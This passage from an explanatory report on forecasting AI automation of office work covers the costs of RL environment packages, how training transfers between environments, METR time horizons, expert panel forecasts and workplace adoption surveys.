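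However, labs' budgets are unlikely to stay fixed for long. The first 170 packages would save employers about $86 billion over two years. A lab that captured even a twentieth of those savings would earn over four times what it spent, which would give it good reason to spend more. Building packages for all roughly 6,500 work tasks that pass the profit test would cost about $38 billion, including $23 billion for training tasks and software copies. Labs could plausibly spend that much by the end of the decade if OpenAI's training expenses grow as the company expects.

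A shortage of builders could last longer than a shortage of money, because suppliers struggle to supervise experts and keep quality high. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain about many useless environments whose makers had an AI model quickly generate a buggy copy of a website. At $100 an hour, the $3.5 million for a package's tasks and software pays for 35,000 hours, or about 17 years of one person's work. The first 170 packages would need about 3,000 people for a year, and all 6,500 would need more than 110,000.

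If builders' time limits how many packages get made, a fall in package costs increases output only when it comes from using less of that time. Cheaper computing would not change the number of packages, but agents that halved the builder hours needed per package would double it, even if suppliers kept the savings and charged labs the same price. A forecaster therefore needs to know why environments are getting cheaper as well as how fast.

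### How much the other inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time. The two years of use are the three-year payback period minus one year spent building.

| Input | Starting value | Values tried | Digital wages, profit limit | Digital wages, $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks per package | 1,000 | 10,000 or 100 | 70% or nearly 100% | 9% or 45% |
| Adoption | 10% | 2% or 50% | 79% or nearly 100% | 27% in both |
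| Payback period | 3 years | 2 or 6 years | 92% or 99% | 27% in both |
| Building time | 1 year | 2 years or 6 months | 92% or 98% | 27% in both |
| Standard deviation of log wages | 1.5 | 2 or 1 | 97% or 99% | 45% or 13% |

When profit is the limit, the number of training tasks affects the estimate most, followed by adoption, the payback period, building time and the wage spread. This order partly depends on how widely each input varies in the table. Adoption ranks above the payback period and building time only because a forecaster can be wrong about it by a factor of five, while the working years vary less.

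If a developer has to recover the cost itself and captures a fifth of the saving, its break-even wage bill at 10% adoption is the same as if it captured all of the saving at 2% adoption. In either case, tasks with 79% of digital wages would pass.

With a $1 billion budget, the number of training tasks still affects the estimate most, and the wage spread moves from last place to second. This is because 170 packages cover much more of the wage bill if a few huge work tasks account for much of it than if wages are spread more evenly. A forecaster who thinks money will be short therefore gains more from estimating the wage bills of the few hundred largest work tasks than from surveying thousands of small ones.

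Changes in adoption or the payback period don't change the 27% estimate, because all 170 tasks would remain profitable, but they do affect how much work employers hand over to agents. Labs may also spend more if the payback period is longer. At $1 billion a year for three years, they could buy about 510 packages and reach 45% of digital wages.

Building time matters much more when builders are scarce. Suppose 100 teams each build one package at a time, and the forecast date is two years away. If a package takes six months to build, the teams finish 400 packages and reach 40% of digital wages. If it takes one year, they finish 200 and reach 29%, and if it takes two years, they finish 100 and reach 20%.

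The table leaves out a, the share of each work task that agents can take over, because it affects the final answer directly as well as through the break-even wage bill. Under the profit limit, agents take over 11% of all wages if a is 25% and 34% if it is 75%. With the $1 billion budget, they take over 3% and 9%. When profit is the limit, a therefore matters more than any input in the table, so an estimator would gain more from trials of what trained agents can do than from further work on environment prices.

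### How many packages would the economy need?

The estimate so far assumes that each work task needs one package. Transfer between tasks could reduce that number, and differences between workplaces could increase it. The number of packages per task matters as much as the price of a package, since a package that teaches ten tasks costs a tenth as much per task.

Developers may be able to automate work one skill at a time by finding a valuable task that agents do badly, building a package for it, and including the package in the next training run. This requires only that each package cost less than the work is worth, so agents don't have to learn as efficiently as people do. In the calculation, most digital work meets that condition. Mercor (2025) argues for a version of this view, in which people will be needed to create tests and train agents as long as they can do some tasks that agents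 can't.

Mercor, which sells such work, gives an example of why one package may not be enough for a work task. After six months of one project, only 20 people could still write tasks that the model couldn't do. When Mercor gave the agent more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 participants could contribute again. If the easy part of a work task needs one package and the long, difficult part needs another, 10,000 packages would be too few.

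Another possibility is that training on enough different environments gives agents a general ability that makes most packages unnecessary. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who work at Mechanize, compare this to GPT-3 in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, developers usually trained a model separately for each language task. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples because it had trained on a large amount of varied text. Barnett and colleagues thought in June 2025 that abilities gained through RL still generalised poorly, but expected training on thousands of diverse environments to change that.

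This route would probably be expensive, by their own figures. They estimate that a person would need about six years of continuous work to do the mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. To use as much computing for RL as labs use to train a leading model on text, they think developers would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years. That is roughly 88 million hours, or 11 million training tasks at 8 hours each, slightly more than the 10 million needed to cover all 10,000 digital work tasks one by one in the calculation above. General training therefore saves money only if its tasks cost much less than $2,000 each, or if it succeeds well before reaching that scale.

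Barnett and colleagues hope to get cheap training tasks by having models reproduce existing software. The original program provides the correct answers, so grading is fairly objective, but writing thorough tests still takes a lot of engineering. They doubt that this alone would lead to full automation, since a model that excels at coding may still be poor at management. Training on software might also do little to help an agent settle a dispute with a supplier.

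A third view is that each workplace needs its own training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a biologist who decides whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. He argues that people are valuable because they pick up such things on the job.

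Patel accepts that it makes sense to teach models to use common tools, such as web browsers, once for everybody. But he thinks most jobs also depend on a lot of company-specific knowledge, and he expects it to take another 5 to 10 years before AI can learn on the job as well as people do. He also sees labs' spending as evidence against the second view, because labs that expected general ability to arrive soon would have little reason to pay for packages that teach models to make PowerPoint slides.

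His argument is convincing for whole jobs, because in the calculation a 100-person firm can't come close to paying for its own package. It is weaker against automating part of a task. Much of what an invoice clerk does is the same in every office, and an agent can look up some of the rest in the firm's files. If people do what remains, the need for local knowledge lowers a, but not every workplace needs its own package. Labs' spending is also weak evidence about transfer, since a lab that expected general ability in three years might still buy packages that pay for themselves in two.

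The next table shows what the different views imply at $5.9 million a package.

| Packages needed | Digital wages, profit limit | Digital wages, $1 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| One for every ten work tasks | Nearly 100% | 38% to 71% |
| One for each work task | 97% | 27% |
| Ten for each work task | 64% | 8% |

The first row has a range because transfer may not reach the tasks where it would be most useful. $1 billion covers 71% of digital wages if the nine extra tasks that each package teaches are also among the largest, but only 38% if they are a random selection of the other tasks. The figure for related tasks is probably between the two, because large tasks such as bookkeeping and customer service involve different skills.

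### What training experiments show about transfer

Training an agent in one environment usually improves its performance in others only slightly. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small models with RL in five environments, including an imitation shopping site, a search tool and a simulated household. Training in one environment raised a model's score there by 15 to 79 percentage points, but raised its scores in the other four by only about 3 points on average.

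Some of the individual effects behind this average are large. Training the bigger model to use the search tool raised its score on the shopping site by 18 points, because it learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Training it in BabyAI, a grid world, cut its shopping score from 29% to 10%. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step.

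Transfer within an environment was much stronger. After the bigger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17% to 78%. Developers may therefore need fewer training tasks per package than the calculation assumes, even if they need a package for nearly every kind of work.

How similar two environments look is a poor guide to whether training in one improves performance in the other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of four environments at a time. As training went on, scores rose in the training environment and fell in unseen ones. Training on a box-pushing puzzle prepared models for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household did, even though the household tasks look much more like laboratory work. The puzzle required more planning and gave the model more information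 to process.

With only four environments, that pattern could be a coincidence. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence. They added irrelevant details to what the models saw during training, which consistently improved results in unseen environments. Estimating the number of packages by grouping O\*NET tasks with similar descriptions, and assigning one package to each group, could therefore give a number that is far off.

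Training on many environments together works better than training on one or a few. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports steady gains from training on 21 environments at once, whereas training on one at a time caused severe losses on other tests. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that training on 10 generated environments made performance much worse, while training on 100 improved it and training on 526 improved it further.

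*Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978. Gains were large up to about 500 environments and smaller after that. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns much sooner, with a smaller gain from the last 10 of its 85 environments than from the 25 before them. These environments are simple, automatically generated sets of tools, so the results don't show that 500 environments would be enough to train agents for work across the economy.

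The mix of training material also matters when the amount stays the same. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 recorded attempts from separate environments scored 12.8% on one test of automation, compared with 33.3% after training on 1,000 attempts from joined environments. In a joined environment, an agent might have to take information from one application and use it in another. On two other tests, training on separate environments left the model slightly worse than it was before training.

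Some learning also carries over to new combinations of familiar tools. *CrossEnv* tested models on combinations of environments that had never appeared together in training, and success rates rose for all three model sizes. The two larger models also improved on tasks that took 24 to 28 steps, although they had trained on tasks of at most 14 steps. If this holds for office work, developers could teach an agent to use an accounting program and an email program without building a package for every job that involves both.

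In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models on different selections from 458,752 generated tasks across 64 imitation apps, then tested them on apps that hadn't appeared in training. As the number of training tasks grew, adding more varied tools and databases became more useful than writing more tasks for the same tools. This suggests that a lab should shift its spending toward new tools and databases as its collection of tasks grows.

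Szot and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts results from the mix of tools, tasks and databases. Its average error was 0.03 on a normalised score for training runs that used up to 16 times more computing than the largest run it was fitted to. A formula based only on the number of tasks had an average error of 0.17.

The calculation assumes a package of 1,000 training tasks and five software copies. For about the same money, a lab could buy 500 training tasks and 12 copies ($5.8 million). Szot and colleagues' findings suggest that training on the second package might transfer better to other work, but don't establish it. Their models learned by copying a stronger model's successful attempts, because running RL for every setting would have cost too much. They also generated their apps automatically, so they didn't have to choose between a $300,000 copy and 68 more training tasks.

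There is less evidence about realistic workplaces. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model than those in most of these experiments, in one detailed simulation of a customer support department. The paper reports that the model's pass rate on new tasks in that simulation rose from 25% to 37%, and that its scores on three outside tests rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. The average gain on the outside tests was more than half the gain in the simulation, compared with less than a tenth in the experiments by Xi and colleagues.

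Larger models and more realistic environments may well transfer better. But one of the outside tests, like the simulation, involves customer service for a shop, and Surge AI, which built the simulation, sells environments. A fair estimate of transfer would average over many kinds of work chosen before training began, including some on which the model might get worse.

Transfer may also be stronger among subjects that a model already knows well. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a review of RL environments, describes strong transfer between mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the text that models first train on, and very little in less familiar areas such as abstract logic. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL on coding tasks also improved the model's mathematics, general reasoning and other agent work. However, one founder told Barber and Denain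 that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities. If familiarity does matter, transfer may be stronger for bookkeeping, whose rules are in many textbooks, than for a firm's way of handling late deliveries, which may not be written down anywhere.

Even if transfer stays weak, developers can keep adding skills to the same model. Xi and colleagues took a model trained on the shopping site and then trained it on a crafting game. It did slightly better at the game than a model trained on the game alone, and its shopping score barely changed (86.5% before and 86.3% after). *Sage-A1.5* describes training separate models for areas such as coding, research and office work, then combining their abilities in one model. Teams can therefore build packages for different kinds of work in parallel, as they would have to for the skill-by-skill approach to cover much of the economy within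 a few years.

None of these experiments measures how many work tasks an agent can learn from one package. A lab could measure this by building packages for 50 work tasks and testing the trained agent on 50 others, chosen in advance, for which it had built nothing. Suppose the agent reaches an acceptable standard on all 50 trained tasks and on 10 of the others that it couldn't do before. It has then learned 60 tasks from 50 packages, or 1.2 per package. But if the untrained tasks are typical, the agent would have learned a fifth of all the remaining work tasks from the same packages, and the saving would be far larger than 1.2 suggests. The lab should therefore choose the untrained tasks at random from the whole list of digital work, because tasks closely related to the trained ones would make transfer look much wider than it is.

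## Putting a date on the forecast

Trials show what share of work AI agents can do now, but forecasting the share for the end of 2028 also requires a rate of progress. Forecasters can extrapolate past test results, ask panels of experts, or model the inputs to progress, such as computing and training environments. These methods can give dates several years apart for the same ability.

### How METR measures time horizons

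The best-known trend comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives each model six attempts at each task in a large set, mostly drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it also pays skilled professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the model has a 50% time horizon of two hours.

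A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who wanted dependable work could therefore have given GPT-5 only about a third of such tasks.

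Horizons probably overstate how well agents would do in an ordinary job. The people METR pays have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could finish in two hours, and an experienced employee might finish much faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

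### Which doubling time to use

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth if the trend continues for two years |
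|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Almost 300-fold |

In two years, a 4-hour horizon would grow to about 53 hours at the slowest rate and nearly 1,200 hours at the fastest. The fastest rate fits recent progress best, but it is based on the fewest models and the shortest period.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's older set of tasks and 131 days with its new set. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made progress between the two look faster. A forecaster could reasonably use 131 days as a central value and the other two doubling times as a range.

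It is less clear that the trend applies to office work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but started at very different lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A forecaster can therefore use METR's growth rate more safely than its current horizons, and the starting point is better taken from trials of the work being forecast.

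### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR can measure a model's horizon well only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. The newer set has 31 tasks that take people 8 hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes, the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For a model that strong, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a few very long tasks and on the curve's assumed shape, so one more success or failure could move the horizon by many hours.

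METR can still measure the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Mythos Preview it was 3 hours 6 minutes. If the model's 50% horizon was 16 hours, that was about five times as long, a difference of 2.4 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so if they double every 131 days, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 10 months after they reached 50%. The delay would be about 7 months with a doubling time of 89 days and 15 months with one of 196 days.

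Many employers need agents to succeed more than 80% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require far more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. For work such as releasing payments, a forecaster has to test reliability directly.

### From a horizon to a share of work

Converting a horizon into a share of work requires an assumption about how long tasks take. It also requires a curve, and a simple one is

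chance of success = horizon ÷ (horizon + task length)

This curve, of the type METR fits, gives a 50% chance of success when the task is as long as the horizon and 80% when it is a quarter as long. The gap between the two horizons is therefore fourfold, slightly smaller than the fivefold gap above.

Suppose an office has ten tasks that take half an hour each, ten that take 3 hours and ten that take 25 hours, for a total of 285 hours.

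| 50% horizon | Half-hour tasks | 3-hour tasks | 25-hour tasks | Share of tasks | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 89% | 57% | 14% | 53% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 97% | 84% | 39% | 73% | 45% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 96% | 72% | 89% | 75% |

At a 4-hour horizon, the agent completes more than half of the tasks but only a fifth of the work, measured in hours, because long tasks account for most of the hours. If short tasks came up often enough that tasks of each length took the same total hours per year, the agent would complete 53% of the work. Forecasters therefore need to know how often tasks of each length occur.

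Increasing the horizon from 4 hours to 64 takes four doublings, or about 17 months at 131 days per doubling. The table's percentages aren't capable shares, because they apply only to work that resembles the tasks used to measure the horizon and they include successes that an employer couldn't predict in advance.

### Extrapolating a pass rate

A forecaster can avoid the conversion by extrapolating a pass rate on paid work. Mazeika and colleagues reported a top score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and the top score was 15.8% in July 2026.

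If the score keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a month, it will reach about 23% by the end of 2026 and 34% by July 2027. But progress on a test often starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again near 100%. One way to allow for this is to extrapolate the odds (passes divided by failures). The odds rose about sevenfold in nine months. If they keep growing at that rate, the score will reach 36% by the end of 2026 and 73% by July 2027.

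The same two scores thus support forecasts of 34% and 73% for only a year ahead. Both forecasts may be too high, because some of the rise came from better agent setups, which may not improve as much again.

### Waves and tides

Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech used workers' ratings to study progress across a much wider range of work. They had GPT-4 pick out the O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 turned these into short written assignments containing all the necessary information. The team gave the assignments to 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with a limit of 700 words per answer.

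Mertens and colleagues had people with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rate five answers to an assignment, without telling them that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer as minimally sufficient without edits. By July 2026, the researchers had over 60,000 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, and 60% of the answers had scored at least 7.

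Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. They estimate that when a task is ten times as long, the success rate falls from 60% to about 53%. When they reanalysed METR's original data, they found a relationship four times as steep. They tested whether METR's very short tasks or errors in their own task lengths could explain the difference, and found both explanations unlikely. They think the kind of work matters more, since METR's tasks have more definite right answers.

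The steepness of the curve affects how suddenly automation would arrive. If the curve is steep, models go from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to passing nearly all of them within a short time, which Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave". Their evidence favours a flatter curve, where success rises gradually on tasks of every length, like a "rising tide".

The steepness also affects the share of work the agent can do at a given moment. Suppose the agent in the office above still passes 57% of 3-hour tasks, but its success falls with task length as gradually as Mertens and colleagues found. It would then pass 62% of the half-hour tasks and 51% of the 25-hour ones. Its share of the hours would be 52%, compared with 20% on the steeper curve.

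Doubling times mean little when success rates fall this slowly as tasks get longer, because a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which models succeed half the time. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of tasks models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than any of METR's figures. Yet the failure rate on tasks of a given length took more than two years to halve. They prefer to measure progress by success rates, which are also better for forecasting the share of work AI can do.

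If the pace continues, they project that models will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They project 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's. They describe these figures as an upper bound, because growth in computing may slow.

The projection is also limited as a forecast about agents, because the models only had to write an answer and didn't have to find information, open files or operate software. An assignment about a supplier dispute would include the relevant facts, whereas a clerk has to look for them in the accounts and perhaps phone the warehouse. A task also qualified if a model could save a tenth of the worker's time, so an acceptable answer may complete only a small part of the task. The capable share for these tasks would therefore be far below the projected 88% to 97%.

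### What forecasters expect

Expert panels can consider obstacles that a trend line leaves out. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) about the future of AI.

One of its questions is about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a prediction-market website, reproduces the panel's forecasts from before November 2025. Experts predicted 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. People would still be working during these hours, with AI assisting them. If AI saved a tenth of the time in the assisted hours, the 2030 forecast would mean saving less than 2% of all work hours.

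In February 2026, the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. At the time, traders in another prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, thought the top score at the end of the year was about as likely to be above 30% as below it. That 30% is between the results of the two extrapolations from July's score, which are 23% and 36%.

Forecasting panels have often underestimated progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter on the article noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved 3 of the 15, so the jump was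 smaller than it looks. But the institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests.

Forecasters who follow the tests closely have made the same mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR staff member describes making predictions about software engineering on 14 January and finding them much too conservative a month later.

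Expert forecasts of time horizons can differ widely from trends. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

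The same experts gave a 50% chance that a model would succeed on 80% of 8-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Extrapolating from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours gives a much earlier date. Reaching 8 hours takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen between September 2026 and early 2027, depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used. Most of the panel probably answered without knowing about the Mythos result, so answers they give later may be closer to the trend.

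The panel's date for artificial general intelligence is less useful for forecasting what share of work agents can automate. The median expert's date is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. To meet the definition, a system must be able to outperform a professional who is better than about 90% of their peers, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Agents could take over most office work decades before they met that standard in the last occupation. The definition also allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a person, so a system could meet it without being cost-effective.

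In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a question closer to the cost-effective share. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and told respondents to credit AI with an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one, it surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance.

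Yet the median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, about half a percentage point more than typical official forecasts. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected it at different dates. Even a perfect date for the capable share would leave most of that disagreement in place, so a forecast of the adopted share needs separate evidence about employers.

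### Modelling the inputs

Forecasters can also predict the inputs that produce better agents and estimate what those inputs would achieve. The AI Futures Model, for example, predicts when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the model uses METR's horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" this ability requires. Effective compute is the amount of computing adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the computing needed for a result doubles effective compute.

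Suppose an ability needs 100 times today's effective compute. If computing and methods each improve threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and reaches the target in about 2.1 years. If a chip shortage cuts the growth in computing to 1.5-fold a year, reaching the target takes about 3.1 years. A trend line based on test results can't reflect this delay until the results themselves slow down. But the 100-fold requirement is usually a guess, and if the true figure were 1,000, the first estimate would also rise to about 3.1 years.

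Environment packages can serve as inputs in the same way. At $5.9 million per package, $1 billion a year buys about 170. Suppose labs start spending at the beginning of 2027, build the packages for the largest work tasks first, and need a year for each batch. With agents taking over half of each task, the packages would cover about 6% of all US wages by the end of 2027, 9% by the end of 2028 and 10% by the end of 2029. Each batch adds less than the one before because the largest tasks are covered first. Labs would have to increase their spending every year to keep the share rising steadily.

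### Are better environments already in the trend?

A forecaster who extrapolates test results and then adds the effect of better training environments may count the same progress twice. Greenblatt made this argument in 2025 against people who expected a jump in ability once AI labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks to insiders like a reason to expect faster progress. Without new advances, the trend would slow.

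Suppose the time horizon is 4 hours and has been quadrupling every year. Better environments account for one of the two doublings each year, and everything else accounts for the other. If the trend continues, the horizon will be 64 hours after two years. Someone who adds another doubling each year for better environments gets 256 hours, which would be right only if environments started to contribute a factor of four a year instead of two. If they contributed a factor of three, the horizon would reach 144 hours, and if they stopped improving, it would reach 16.

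One objection is that labs have only recently started to take environments seriously. Greenblatt replies that the money and staff will come from other projects that were nearly as useful, as they have whenever labs changed their priorities. Environments could be a much better use of resources than anything labs did before, but he has seen little public evidence for this. Another objection is that labs have been wasting compute on badly run training and will make a sudden advance when they fix it. Greenblatt estimates that even a fourfold gain in effective compute would equal only about half a year of normal progress.

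Some commenters on his post were less sure. One doubted that the trend already accounts for everything, since labs are short of people and of opportunities to test ideas. Another pointed out that arguably only Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and that this took a year and a half. By analogy, labs might need until 2026 or 2027 to do the new kind of RL well. A third noted that METR's trend is noisy and covers only about two years without the earliest models.

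Greenblatt allows for real breaks in the trend. He counts perhaps two in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning and training language models on huge amounts of text. If breaks come at random about once every ten years, there is an 18% chance of at least one in a two-year forecast and a 39% chance in a five-year one. He is also sympathetic to rates of one every 7 or 20 years, which put the five-year chance at 51% or 22%. A forecaster can include a break as a separate scenario instead of speeding up the central trend.

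Progress since then has exceeded the expectations of some people at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works. Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a large breakthrough. Its 2026 post on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports that several models in a row beat its author's expectations and estimates a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months in 2025. This is evidence for using one of the shorter doubling times, but it doesn't show that environments caused the speed-up, because labs also increased their computing power and improved their methods in the same period.

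Greenblatt's argument is strongest for software engineering, where labs have been building environments the longest. METR's trend includes little or no accounting or insurance work, so it can't already reflect the effect of the first good environments for those jobs. A forecaster who adds packages for office work to a trend in software ability therefore isn't necessarily double-counting. Adding the same packages to a trend in office-work scores from 2026 would be harder to justify, because labs were already buying environments for office work by then.

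### What has happened at work

Surveys show that people use AI for many tasks but hand few of them over completely. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed Americans about ten common work tasks. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

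The 20% is a share of workers. It includes anyone who has handed over a single task, even one that takes an hour a month, so the share of work handed over is much smaller. The percentages for individual tasks are closer to an adopted share.

| | Designing software | Maintaining records |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who do the task and use AI for it | 57% | 25% |
| Workers for whom AI does all or nearly all of it | 10% | Under 7% |

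Designing software had the highest figure in both rows, and the other eight tasks were also below 7% in the second row. The 10% adoption rate used earlier to calculate environment costs is therefore at the top of what workers reported in mid-2026, and it is a reasonable average for the following two years only if adoption grows.

The survey also shows why using AI doesn't always save labour. Workers said a task took less time in 37% of cases where AI did part of it, and in 53% where AI did most or all of it. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Workers used two-thirds of AI's output with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes, so a person still handled almost every piece of work. All these figures depend on workers' estimates of their own time, which may be inaccurate.

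Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is the first in a monthly series that began in October. Several of its questions differ from those in the March and July surveys, so a change in results between July and October could come partly from the new wording.

The US Census Bureau asks firms, not workers, whether they use AI. A firm where one department uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed most of its office work to agents. The percentage of firms that report using AI is useful for tracking how AI spreads among firms, but it can be far higher than the adopted share.

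Output can also lag behind AI use within a single kind of work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases of finished software. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed for a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, a release takes 80% as long as before, so a team can produce 25% more releases. Measuring only coding speed would greatly overstate the gain in output.

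Adoption also lags behind ability because, as Mertens and colleagues note, giving a model the information it needs can be expensive or against the rules. One forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects slow adoption to delay job losses, but adds that competition from firms that use AI heavily may force other firms to adjust faster. The site's median forecast is that total US employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035.

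A forecaster can estimate when the adopted share will reach a given level by extrapolating the odds of adoption, as with the pass rate. Suppose that at the end of 2026, employers who use agents for invoice work pay 5% of all wages for that work, and that the odds double every year. The adopted share would be 10% at the end of 2027, 17% at the end of 2028 and 30% at the end of 2029. If the odds tripled every year instead, the share would reach 32% by the end of 2028. No survey has yet asked the same questions for long enough to show which rate is closer.
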